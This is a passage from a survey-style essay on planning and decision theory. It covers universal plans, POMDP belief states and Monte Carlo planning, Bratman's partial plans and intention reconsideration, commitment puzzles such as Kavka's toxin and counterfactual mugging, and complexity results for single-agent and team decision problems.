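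Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as stored reactions to classes of situations, which take up space but save time when the robot must respond. He favored neither extreme but defended using more space. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, attacked the assumption that sensor readings are independent. He counted the states w that the world can actually be in and found that an average plan grows as w/log w. With ten blocks, w is about 10^10, and w/log₂ w is about 300 million. Actual universal plans for stacking N blocks grow only as N³, which is 1,000 for ten blocks, ignoring a constant factor. They are smaller because their rules use variables, so a single rule such as "if something is on the block you need, move it" covers every block.

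By then the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg distinguished plans that specify an action in every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations, and noted that everyone seemed to accept the distinction. In his original article, he had objected only to the first kind.

Neither side had shown whether structure helps in general. Jonsson and Backstrom (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved that for some planning problems no structure can produce a universal plan that is small, quick to consult, and able to reach the goal from every state where the goal is reachable. "Small" and "quick" here mean polynomial in the size of the problem's description.

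Their proof uses logical formulas made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is NP-complete. With n variables there are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses, so one planning problem can cover every formula with n variables. The actions set each variable to true or false once, and mark a clause as satisfied when one of its parts is true. The starting state marks every clause not in the formula, and the goal is to have every clause marked. A plan exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and it takes at most 8n³ + 2n steps. Consulting a small, quick universal plan at most that many times would therefore decide whether any given formula with n variables can be satisfied. By a theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series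 of ever larger complexity classes built on top of NP. Most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse.

The difficulty disappears if one gives up either small size or speed. A table arranged as a decision tree is quick to consult but can be exponentially large. A program that finds a shortest plan from the current state, takes the first action and then starts again needs little memory but may take exponential time. This program plans from where you are, so Ginsberg's alternative isn't guaranteed to be fast either. Its advantage is that the agent computes actions only for the states it reaches, while the table must be right for every state.

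Jonsson and Backstrom also report a result by Bart Selman: unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some goals in the world of blocks have no small, quick universal plan that always finds the shortest sequence of moves. Blockhead avoids this limit because it moves everything in its way onto the table instead of looking for the shortest sequence.

### Improving a partial plan

The philosopher John Pollock, who also designed an AI system called OSCAR, saw a more basic problem than size. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he argued that an agent often cannot judge an action by itself, because the action's worth depends on what the agent does next. For example, driving to the shop wastes petrol unless the agent then buys something. *Planning Agents*, a paper on systems of this kind, remarks that philosophers have usually concentrated on intentions to perform single actions and not on plans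 of several steps.

Plans are also hard to compare because they differ in how much they cover. A plan to buy milk and mow the lawn may have a higher expected utility than a plan to buy milk, simply because it includes more. It isn't a better way to buy milk, and an agent can adopt the smaller plan now and add the lawn later. Since an agent can usually extend a plan, there may be no best one. The difficulty would disappear if every plan covered everything the agent will ever do, but then the agent would have to choose among universal plans, a task Pollock considered far beyond any real agent.

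Pollock proposed that an agent keep a single master plan, which may be very incomplete, and improve it piece by piece. He called this locally global planning. The agent looks for a small plan to add or a part to change, and accepts the change if it raises the expected utility of the whole master plan. When it has to act, it uses the plan it has, without having to show that the plan is the best, and it can keep improving the plan while carrying it out. Because the agent examines only one change at a time, it can get stuck if two changes are worth making only together, as with the agent that presses red on both tries.

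### Planning from the current belief

The POMDP shows most clearly what an agent can safely forget. Its belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history so far. If the agent has belief state b, takes action a and then observes o, its new belief state is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the chance that the world has moved to state s′. The first factor weights that chance by how likely the observation is in s′, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

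Suppose a plumber knows that one of two pipes leaks, with equal probability, and has a device that points to the leaking pipe 85 percent of the time. After ten readings there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories but only eleven belief states, because the plumber's belief depends only on how many readings pointed left. Seven left readings and three right readings, in any order, give odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the left pipe leaks.

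The plumber can forget the readings and remember only the odds without losing expected utility. Given any plan for the remaining steps, let V(s) be its expected utility from now on if the hidden state is s. After a given history, the plan's expected utility is Σ_s b(s)V(s), which depends on the history only through the belief state b. Two histories with the same belief state therefore have the same best continuation. If utility adds up over the steps, choosing the best continuation at each history doesn't lower the value of any other branch, so the resulting policy has the highest possible ex ante value.

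This works because a POMDP's environment is fixed. The present state and action determine the chances of the next state and observation, and what the agent would have done on other histories has no effect on them. How much memory the agent saves by storing a belief state instead of a history varies from problem to problem, and in a large one there may be almost as many belief states as histories. (Computing the belief state exactly can also be expensive.)

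An agent with a simulator of its environment can plan from its current belief state without listing the possibilities. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng have the agent try each of its A actions C times in the simulator, starting from the present state. The agent repeats this from every resulting state, down to a depth H. It then works backward, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each point.

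The deepest level of this tree has (A × C)^H samples. With A = 2 actions, C = 10 samples per action and a depth of H = 5, that is 20^5 = 3.2 million, whether the world has a hundred states or 10^100. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that the C and H needed for any desired accuracy do not depend on the number of states. The computation grows exponentially with H, and H grows as the agent demands more accuracy or cares more about the distant future. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method that relies on the simulator alone needs computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their method assumes that the agent sees the state, but it also works for a POMDP if one treats the whole history as the state.

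David Silver and Joel Veness introduced a more selective search, called POMCP, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). It approximates the belief state with a collection of sampled states instead of calculating it exactly. Each simulation draws one of these states and plays forward from the history reached so far. At histories it has visited before, the search favors actions that have done well, with a bonus for those tried less often. When it reaches a new history, it adds that history to the tree and finishes the simulation with a simple default policy. The search therefore spends most of its simulations on promising lines of play.

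Silver and Veness proved that, with a suitable bonus, POMCP's value estimates converge to the best attainable values, with an average error that shrinks in proportion to log N/N, where N is the number of visits to a history. The result holds in the limit and does not bound the number of simulations a given problem needs. They tested POMCP on a version of Battleship with about 10^18 states and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man with about 10^56. It played both games well, using seconds of computation or less per move.

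After each real action and observation, POMCP keeps the part of the tree below the new history and deletes the rest. In a POMDP, the deleted branches can no longer affect anything the agent will receive. In counterfactual mugging, POMCP would delete the branch where the coin landed tails, and no simulation starting from heads would produce the $100.

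## The case for committing to coarse plans, rules and dispositions

An agent that plans only from where it is refuses Omega on heads, so it never collects the $100 on tails. It could collect the money without a complete policy if it had a standing commitment to honor any deal it would have accepted beforehand. Several philosophers and computer scientists defend this kind of middle course, in which an agent makes a few broad commitments early and decides the rest as situations arise. Most of them started with the limits on an agent's time and attention and considered predictors later.

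### Partial plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which builds on a theory from his 1987 book, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it arises. Thinking takes time, so someone who decides early can later act on reasoning they wouldn't have time for in the moment. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own actions on other days.

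The plans that serve these purposes are partial. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not decided how to get to the airport. The intention gives him a problem to solve and limits the solutions. He also plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he weighs only the bus and a cab. His plans must be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and he has to work out the means in time to carry them out.

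Suppose a traveler has three possible flights, five ways to spend the afternoon and four ways to reach the airport. That makes 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 complete plans. If he settles the flight first, then the afternoon, then the transport, he considers at most 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 options. But he may choose a flight that rules out the best afternoon.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns the theory into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes ways to complete the agent's partial plans, and another proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A "compatibility filter" then discards options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter must take much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time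 and place, even if this lets through some options that conflict in other ways.

Vague plans also rule out fewer options. In their example, an agent plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book afterward. The plans conflict if she has already decided to pay for the book in cash, but not if she has left the payment method open, because she can then use a credit card.

### Twenty kinds of request

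A rule is coarser still, since it fixes one response for a whole class of situations. Suppose a charity receives twenty kinds of request and can grant or refuse each kind. It then has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible policies. If it sorts the kinds into three classes and treats every request in a class alike, it has only 2^3 = 8.

Suppose the charity receives each kind of request once, and we measure the value of granting a request relative to refusing it. Granting each of the eight emergency requests is worth 3, and granting each of the seven repeat applications is worth −2. Of the five travel requests, three are worth 4 each to grant and two are worth −5 each. The best possible policy grants the emergency requests and the three good travel requests, for a total of 24 + 12 = 36. The best of the eight coarse policies grants all the emergency and travel requests, for a total of 24 + 12 − 10 = 26,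 which is 10 less.

Let G be the total value of the requests in a class that are worth granting, and let B be the total harm from granting the others. A policy that judges each request on its merits gets G from the class. A policy that treats them all alike gets G − B if it grants them and zero if it refuses them, so the better of these choices loses the smaller of G and B. That loss is zero exactly when G or B is zero, so a coarse rule loses nothing when every request in a class calls for the same response, however much the requests differ otherwise.

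A good sorting may be hard to find, however, because there are 580,606,446 ways to sort twenty kinds of request into three classes, far more than the number of policies. The charity saves work only if it already has a sensible sorting, from experience or from a feature its staff can see at a glance.

Comparing eight policies with a million also overstates the rule's advantage. If the right response to one kind of request doesn't depend on the responses to the others, the charity can find the best policy with twenty separate comparisons, and the rule saves it only seventeen. The rule helps more when responses interact, because the charity can evaluate each of the eight coarse policies as a whole. In Demski and colleagues' button problem, an agent that judges its two presses separately can settle on red. An agent whose rule puts both presses in one class compares only red twice with green twice,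 and chooses green. But the same rule earns nothing in Dai's problem of the numbered copies, because it makes the copies choose the same letter when they need to choose different ones.

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998), a study of strategies for avoiding or simplifying decisions, proposes as a rough principle that rational people minimize the sum of the costs of deciding and the costs of error. Suppose thinking through a request costs the charity 1. Thinking through all twenty leaves 36 − 20 = 16, while the rule leaves 26, ignoring the work of setting it up. If the charity applies the rule to emergencies and repeat applications and thinks through each of the five travel requests, it is left with 36 − 5 = 31. This mixture beats the pure rule as long as thinking through a request costs less than 2.

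Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit classify decision strategies by when the thinking is done. Rules require much thought in advance and little later. Someone who takes a small step, such as living with a partner before deciding on marriage, does little thinking now and leaves the rest for later. Rules suit agents who face many similar decisions or who need others to be able to predict them. But they produce bad results in cases their makers did not foresee, as when a ban on dogs in restaurants keeps out a police officer's bomb-sniffing German shepherd. A presumption, which can be overridden for a strong enough reason, avoids some of these errors but requires the agent to judge which reasons are strong enough.

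### Reopening a commitment

Bratman considers a man who has decided to go to the theater instead of a piano concert and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and it may upset other plans built around the theater. So it can be reasonable for him to go to the theater even if reconsidering would have changed his mind. People cannot deliberate each time about whether to reconsider, so they rely on habits. Bratman counts a habit as reasonable if its expected long-run effect is good enough.

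Bratman and colleagues add an override to the artificial agent's filter, a list of conditions that bring a discarded option back for consideration. In their example, a robot named Rosie is sent to repair a computer screen and plans to replace the picture tube. If she finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down, the plan is worth reopening. If she finds that she could repair the old tube slightly more cheaply, weighing the two options may take more effort than the saving justifies. Making the override more sensitive wastes more deliberation but misses fewer opportunities. They argue that no design can avoid both errors, because if the override reopened a plan exactly when that would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option without deliberating.

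Researchers have tested such settings in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent moves around filling holes for points while new holes appear. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* reviews these experiments. In one, Pollack and Ringuette had the agent reconsider whenever a new hole was worth more than its current target by a fixed margin. Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every tick of the clock with agents that always finished what they had started. The agents that always finished did better when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered at every tick did better when it changed very fast.

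A point score is specific to Tileworld. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would generalize it, but Cariani objects that this takes almost as much computation as deliberating. He proposes that the agent reopen a plan when a new option is much better in at least one respect that the agent can check with almost no computation, such as its points or its distance. This rule can miss real improvements, because an option that is a little better in every respect but not much better in any one won't cause the agent to reopen its plan.

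When an agent reopens a commitment, how much it must recalculate depends on how far that commitment affects its other commitments. If the charity reopens its rule on travel and leaves the other two classes alone, it has 2^5 = 32 combinations to consider, or five separate comparisons if the responses don't interact. But if refusing travel would lead applicants to present their trips as emergencies, the charity cannot hold its emergency rule fixed, and in the worst case it must consider all 1,048,576 policies again. Bratman describes a milder form of this problem. People adjust their other plans to fit an intention, so someone who reconsiders it has to check those plans against each alternative and work out new means.

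### The toxin and rule worship

A different difficulty arises when the reward for commitment comes before the act. In a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a period of sickness but no lasting harm. In a version by the philosopher Edward McClennen, which Bratman discusses, a machine tests both the intention and the capacity to act on it. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon the drinker has nothing to gain from drinking, and anyone who can foresee this will fail the test. An agent disposed to reopen the question therefore never gets the million, even though reopening it takes almost no computation.

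McClennen argues in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that one should be a "resolute chooser", who forms the plan at midnight and drinks the toxin the next day because a general policy of sticking to such plans has better results. He thinks Bratman should agree. Bratman values stable intentions partly because they let people coordinate with their future selves, and the midnight self and the afternoon self have a coordination problem.

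Bratman disagrees because of an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the view that right acts are those that follow the rules with the best consequences. Suppose someone who keeps promises only because the practice has good results sees that breaking a promise to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. Smart called keeping it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman therefore defends habits only where the better choice is not obvious. When abandoning a plan is obviously worth the trouble, he thinks a person who reflects on both rules and acts should abandon it, unless he has reason to distrust his own judgment. In the afternoon it is obvious that drinking the toxin brings only sickness, so Bratman's defense of habits does not apply.

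Defenders of resolute choice have replied that drinking need not be rule worship. Smart's promise-keeper ignores something that makes his case an exception, whereas the drinker knew at midnight exactly how the afternoon would look and formed the plan with that in mind. Nothing has changed since, so he can reasonably refuse to reconsider a question he has already considered properly. This reply explains why he may leave the question closed, but it is less convincing for someone who is already reconsidering it, with the glass in front of him and the money in the bank.

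Bratman suspects that the unrestricted view may be right for designers of artificial agents. A designer can build in the rules that work best over the long run and never face a conflict between the rule and the act, because the designer doesn't perform the act. But the view may not be right for a machine that can examine its own rules. Such a machine would justify its rules and its acts by the same standard, as Bratman's reflective person does, so Smart's objection would apply to it too.

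### Resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton defends firmness in a different case, where the agent's judgment is likely to get worse. A smoker who has resolved to quit may come to believe, with a cigarette in reach, that one more would do no harm. If he reconsiders, he will sincerely conclude that he should smoke. Holton argues that the smoker can rationally decline to reconsider both what he will do and what it would be best to do, so that he never forms the new belief. Holton develops this account in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, where he disagrees with Bratman about when a person should reconsider a resolution.

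In *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, Holton (2009) distinguishes two principles that are easy to confuse. The weak principle is that I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that I should reconsider and revise it when the time comes. The strong principle is that I shouldn't form an intention if I now believe that I should revise it if I did reconsider. The smoker's resolution violates the strong principle but satisfies the weak one, as long as he has good reason not to reconsider. Getting from the weak principle to the strong one requires the further assumption that I should reconsider whenever doing so would lead me to a reasonable change of mind.

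The toxin drinker could try the same defense, since he too would drop his intention if he thought again. But nothing clouds his judgment in the afternoon, so he lacks the smoker's reason for not reconsidering. The distinction shows that firmness can be consistent, but he still needs another reason to be firm.

Philosophers often analyze a resolution as an intention to act together with a second intention not to let the first one slip. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) questions why the second intention should survive when the first is failing, since temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. An artificial agent would have a related problem if the same process both reopened plans and evaluated how attractive the alternatives are.

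### Dispositions, assurances and threats

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier applied the idea of commitment to dealings between people. He compared straightforward maximizers, who always choose the act that is best for them, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with others they expect to cooperate too. Constrained maximization is a single disposition that covers every encounter, and it benefits the people who have it if people can recognize one another's dispositions well enough.

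Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer deceives a constrained one with probability q. The average payoffs are

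constrained: ½(1 + p) + ½(1 − q)

straightforward: ½(1 + 2q) + ½

The constrained maximizers do better when p is more than three times q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, for example, they average 1.35 against 1.20.

Gauthier at one time went further and held that if a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) tests this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* by imagining two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. You threaten to explode a bomb unless I serve you, and my only protection is to become someone who ignores threats. I do so, reasonably expecting to be better off. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational for me to refuse even though I know this will kill us both. Gauthier first accepted this conclusion but later revised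 his view.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, assesses plans by whether carrying them out leaves a person better off. Under one of his conditions, as listed by MacIntosh (2022), a rational person doesn't carry out an intention if she expects doing so to leave her worse off than if she had never had it. Suppose a farmer promises to help with a neighbor's harvest next week in return for help with his own this week. The help he receives leaves him 10 better off, and the help he gives leaves him 4 worse off. Keeping the promise therefore leaves him 6 better off than if he had never made it, so it passes the test. If a person threatens to blow up a shared island and the threat doesn't work, carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so it fails the test. Intending to carry it out is then irrational too.

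Drinking the toxin passes Gauthier's test, since a million dollars and a day's sickness are better than neither. Paying Omega fails it, because an agent that pays on heads is $10 worse off than if it had never intended to pay. The drinker gets the million in the same course of events in which he drinks, whereas the agent gets the $100 only if the coin lands tails. So although updateless theorists count Gauthier among their predecessors, his test departs from the policy with the best ex ante value exactly when the benefits of a commitment fall on a branch that did not happen.

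### Keeping faith with an earlier self

A recent restatement of updateless choice uses the language of commitment to cover that branch as well. It argues that updateless theorists should present their view as one general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, rather than as an account of which act is rational. The agent then pays Omega out of loyalty to its earlier self, while granting that paying now only loses $10. The commitment also covers deals that nobody foresaw, and rejecting it in advance would be odd, since by definition it includes only commitments that are good to make.

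This answers part of the charge of rule worship, because the agent no longer claims that the act is best by its current judgment. It doesn't settle the hardest cases. In a problem from the philosopher William MacAskill, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box means a few hours of cleaning. A predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right-hand box. The predictor is wrong once in 10^24 cases. An agent committed to the left-hand box almost always avoids the cleaning and has a 10^-24 risk of burning to death. This is the better commitment unless such a death is more than about 10^24 times as bad as the cleaning. An agent that keeps the commitment must therefore take the left-hand box even when it sees the bomb inside. Bratman's exception for obvious cases is meant to prevent such choices, but adding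 it gives up the guarantee that made the commitment valuable.

The restatement also requires most of the computation that coarse plans avoid. The charity's rule leaves eight policies to compare. "Do what it would have been good to commit to" is a short rule, but to apply it to a new case the agent has to work out which response had the best ex ante value. If responses interact, the agent has to compare whole policies, as in UDT 1.1. The answer may also depend on how much the earlier self had thought about such cases.

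An agent with limited time could plan from its current situation by default and consult its earlier commitments only when someone has plausibly predicted its response or will learn of it. This test would work like the override in Bratman and colleagues' design, and it would make the same two kinds of error. It could trigger too easily, so that the agent reconstructs past commitments even for a routine purchase like bread, or too rarely, so that the agent pays a blackmailer who had counted on being mistaken for an ordinary creditor.

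## How hard it is to find the best policy, for one agent and for a team

The three views disagree about how hard it is to find the best policy and what kinds of structure make it easy. They also disagree about whether an agent can reach the best policy by improving one response at a time, whether it can recompute the part of a plan it has reached without reconsidering the rest, and what a standard may demand of an agent that cannot meet it. Complexity theorists have studied how hard the search is most closely. In their results, the difficulty depends less on the number of policies than on what the agent can see and whether it has to coordinate with others who see something else.

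### One agent

Planning takes polynomial time when the agent sees the full state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that it is also P-complete, so even highly parallel computers most likely cannot do it much faster. The proof turns a logic circuit into a planning problem. The agent starts at the circuit's output and works back toward its inputs. At an OR gate it chooses which incoming wire to follow, and at an AND gate a coin flip decides. It receives a penalty of 1 if it ends at a false input. The agent can be certain of avoiding the penalty exactly when the circuit's output is true, so any planning method can also evaluate circuits, and circuits can carry out any polynomial-time computation.

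Planning becomes PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden. The proof uses a logical formula whose variables are set in turn by the agent and a coin. Before play starts, one clause of the formula is secretly chosen at random, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 at the end if that clause is false. The agent sees every value the coin sets but never learns which clause was chosen, so it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if it can make every clause true however the coin lands. Deciding whether it can do so is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

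The tables that describe this game are small because the state records only which clause was drawn at random, which variable is being set, and whether the clause is already true. With 100 clauses and 50 variables, that takes about 10,000 states, although the variables have 2^50 combinations of values. If the agent could see the clause, it would need to satisfy only that one, and it could work out how by backward induction over the 10,000 states.

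In other problems, the tables can be much longer than an ordinary description. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. The full table for this problem has 10 × 2^20 entries, or about 10 million. When difficulty is measured against the length of a short description, planning is harder even for an agent that sees everything. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, shows that in this setting, finding a policy with a high enough average reward over unlimited time is complete for EXP, the class of problems that take at most exponential time.

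Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if the state is partly hidden and the process has no last step, no algorithm can always tell whether some policy reaches a given value. Rintanen traces the result to machines called probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of letters and move among a finite number of states with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether some string leads it to an accepting state with probability above a given threshold. If the letters are actions and the agent sees nothing, a string is a plan. A search through longer and longer plans may never find one that is good enough or show that none exists.

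When later rewards are discounted, an agent can still get as close as required to the best value by planning a finite number of steps ahead. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The rewards after the 66th step then add up to less than 0.01, so the agent can ignore them, but it still has to solve a 66-step problem with hidden states.

### How large the best policy is

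A problem can be hard and still have a short answer. Liberatore points to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. The answer is a single bit, but no program can compute it in every case. So the difficulty of finding the best policy does not show that the policy is large.

Liberatore (2002), in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, proves that for some decision processes with short descriptions, no circuit of polynomial size represents the best policy unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This holds even though the agent sees the full state. Jonsson and Backstrom had proved a similar result for plans that must always reach a goal. Liberatore's process first draws a random logical formula with n variables and 8n³ clauses. The agent can then stop and collect a reward of 1, or gamble. If it gambles, the process sets every variable to true or false at random, and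 the agent receives 2 × 2^n if these values satisfy the formula.

With three variables there are eight possible settings, and the prize is 16. The agent should gamble if one setting satisfies the formula, because gambling is then worth 16/8 = 2 on average, and stop if none does. The best policy therefore gambles exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so a small circuit for that policy would decide satisfiability for every formula with n variables.

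The theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, and in this process a very simple policy is almost as good. A random setting satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 216 clauses with probability about 3 × 10^-13. An agent that always stops gets 1, and the best policy gets at most about 5 × 10^-12 more. In other cases the gap is much larger. Suppose an agent sees a public encryption key and a bit encrypted with it, and wins a prize for guessing the bit. The best policy decrypts the bit and always wins. If the encryption is secure, every policy small enough to store and quick enough to consult wins only slightly more than half the time.

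As with universal plans, an agent can avoid storing a large policy by working out one action at a time. Liberatore notes that each of these calculations is as hard as finding the best attainable value.

Restricting the search to simple policies does not always make it easy either. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, note that finding the best deterministic policy that looks only at the latest observation is NP-complete, while finding the best single action to repeat forever is easy because the agent can test each action in turn. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the agent may randomize but must use the same probabilities at every step, whatever it sees.

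Their proof amounts to a game about towns. Each day the agent, which can't see where it is, names a town at random and travels there. It pays a fee if it names the town it is in or one next to it. It does best by choosing evenly from the largest set of towns in which no two are neighbors. If that set has eight towns, the agent pays on about one day in eight. Finding the largest such set is NP-hard even when every town has exactly three neighbors. The problem is this hard even though the agent has only one probability per town to choose. If it could see where it was, it would name a town farther away. Liberatore finds that limiting the size of a policy makes it easier to tell whether a good enough one exists. But searching a coarse class of policies is easy only if the class is small enough to list, like the charity's eight policies, or has some further structure.

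### Two people who cannot talk

In the simplest hard case for a team, two members each make one observation and then choose one action, without communicating. A table lists which pairs of actions succeed for each pair of observations. The problem is to decide whether the members can agree beforehand on a rule for each of them so that their actions always succeed. If they could share their observations, they would only have to look up an entry in the table.

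Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, showed that this takes polynomial time if each member has two actions, but is NP-complete if one of them has three. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that it is also NP-complete for three members with two actions each. In their proof, each member receives the number of a logical variable and answers "true" or "false". If all three receive the same number, they must give the same answer, so they must all use the same rule. Each clause of a logical formula then forbids one combination of answers. For example, the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" forbids the answers false, true, false when the members receive the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A rule that always succeeds therefore gives the variables values that make the whole formula true.

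With two members and two actions each, every forbidden combination involves only two answers, so the problem can be written as a formula whose clauses have two parts, which a fast algorithm can solve. The problem becomes hard again if perfect success is impossible and the team wants to fail as rarely as it can. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved this for two sensors that each send one bit to a center, which must decide between two hypotheses.

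A member's best rule is easy to find when the other member's rule is fixed. Suppose each member has 20 possible observations and two actions. For each of its own observations and actions, a member averages the cost over the other's 20 observations, which takes 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 terms. If neither rule is fixed, there are 2^40 pairs of rules, or about a trillion. Trying each of one member's 2^20 rules and finding the other's best reply still takes about 840 million terms, and each extra observation for that member doubles the number of rules to try.

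The members could also take turns improving their rules until neither can improve the result alone. Tsitsiklis and Athans think such a pair of rules is relatively easy to find. They say the real difficulty is the lack of a simple test of whether it is also the best pair. Roy Radner studied a special case in which the random quantities have normal distributions and the cost is quadratic. The cost is then shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so a pair that neither member can improve alone is also the best pair. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that the best rules in this case are linear functions of the observations.

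The difficulty also depends on what the members know about each other's observations. The problem is easy if one of them can always tell what the other has seen. It is also easy for the two sensors if their readings are independent given the true hypothesis. Each sensor then does best by ranking its readings by how strongly they favor one hypothesis and choosing a cutoff. With 20 possible readings there are 21 cutoffs, so the team compares 21 × 21 = 441 pairs instead of a trillion.

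### One agent's branches as a team

Tsitsiklis and Athans write about separate decision makers. Applying their result to one agent's selves in different branches is an interpretation, but the same mathematics applies. Suppose an agent may face any of 20 situations and must answer "yes" or "no" in whichever one arises. A predictor has a list of clauses, each forbidding one combination of answers in three of the situations. It draws a clause at random, predicts the agent's answers in those three situations, and pays $100 unless they match the forbidden combination.

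If the agent's reward in each situation depended only on its answer there, it could find the best policy with 20 comparisons. Here it has to find answers that together satisfy every clause, which is an NP-complete problem for an arbitrary number of situations. Updating does not help, because an agent in situation 7 doesn't know which answer is better until it knows what it would say in the other situations. It still has to solve the whole formula or guess.

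An agent with a good memory faces an easier problem along a single branch, because its later self knows everything its earlier self saw. This is like a team in which one member can tell what the other has seen. Selves in different branches don't have this advantage, because neither has seen the other's observation.

### Teams that act over time

Decentralized problems can be hard with as few as two moves. In Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, one controller sees the state exactly and is penalized for changing it. A second controller then sees a noisy version of the result and tries to cancel what remains. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, proved that a version with finitely many values is NP-complete, which they think explains why earlier attempts to solve it by computer failed.

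Over many steps the problem becomes a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, a kind of problem that Bernstein and colleagues proved NEXP-complete. Their proof translates a tiling puzzle into a planning problem for only two agents. The puzzle specifies some types of square tile, rules about which types may be neighbors, a tile for the upper left corner and the size of the grid. The task is to decide whether the grid can be tiled under those rules. The size is written as a number, so a few digits can describe a very large grid.

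In the translated problem, the process draws two squares of the grid at random and shows one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses 1 if the squares are the same but the tiles differ, if the upper left corner gets the wrong tile, or if the squares are neighbors and the tiles break the rules. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so the team can be sure of losing nothing only if both agents follow the same valid tiling. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares the process takes about 40 steps, but each agent's policy needs an entry for each of 1,048,576 squares. A single agent that saw both squares would only have to name two compatible tiles, and its choices for different pairs wouldn't have to fit together.

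The tables describing this process are small because the state keeps only enough information to tell whether the two squares match or touch, not the squares themselves. Chance draws the bits of the squares alternately, so to check for a match, for example, the state needs to hold only one bit until the next arrives.

Bernstein and colleagues expect that any algorithm for Dec-POMDPs takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a single agent. They also show that the problem is just as hard when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A lone agent's belief state contains all it needs to know about the past. A team member must also consider what its partners may have seen, because this determines what they will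 do.

If the agents share every observation, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP again. More limited communication may not make it easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify kinds of team problem whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P, depending for example on whether the agents' actions and observations affect each other. In each kind they study, adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged. A team that is penalized for sending messages, or whose messages are incomplete, still has to plan what to do with private information.

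### Coming close to the best

These proofs still allow a team to do well. The tiling game draws each pair of squares with probability 2^-40, so two agents who follow the same tiling with a single flaw lose only about a trillionth of a point on average. But any method that estimates the lowest possible loss to within a fixed factor must return zero exactly when a valid tiling exists, so it also solves the puzzle. No polynomial-time method can therefore give such an estimate for Dec-POMDPs. The same argument rules out such a method for finite-horizon POMDPs unless P equals PSPACE, and for one-shot teams unless P equals NP.

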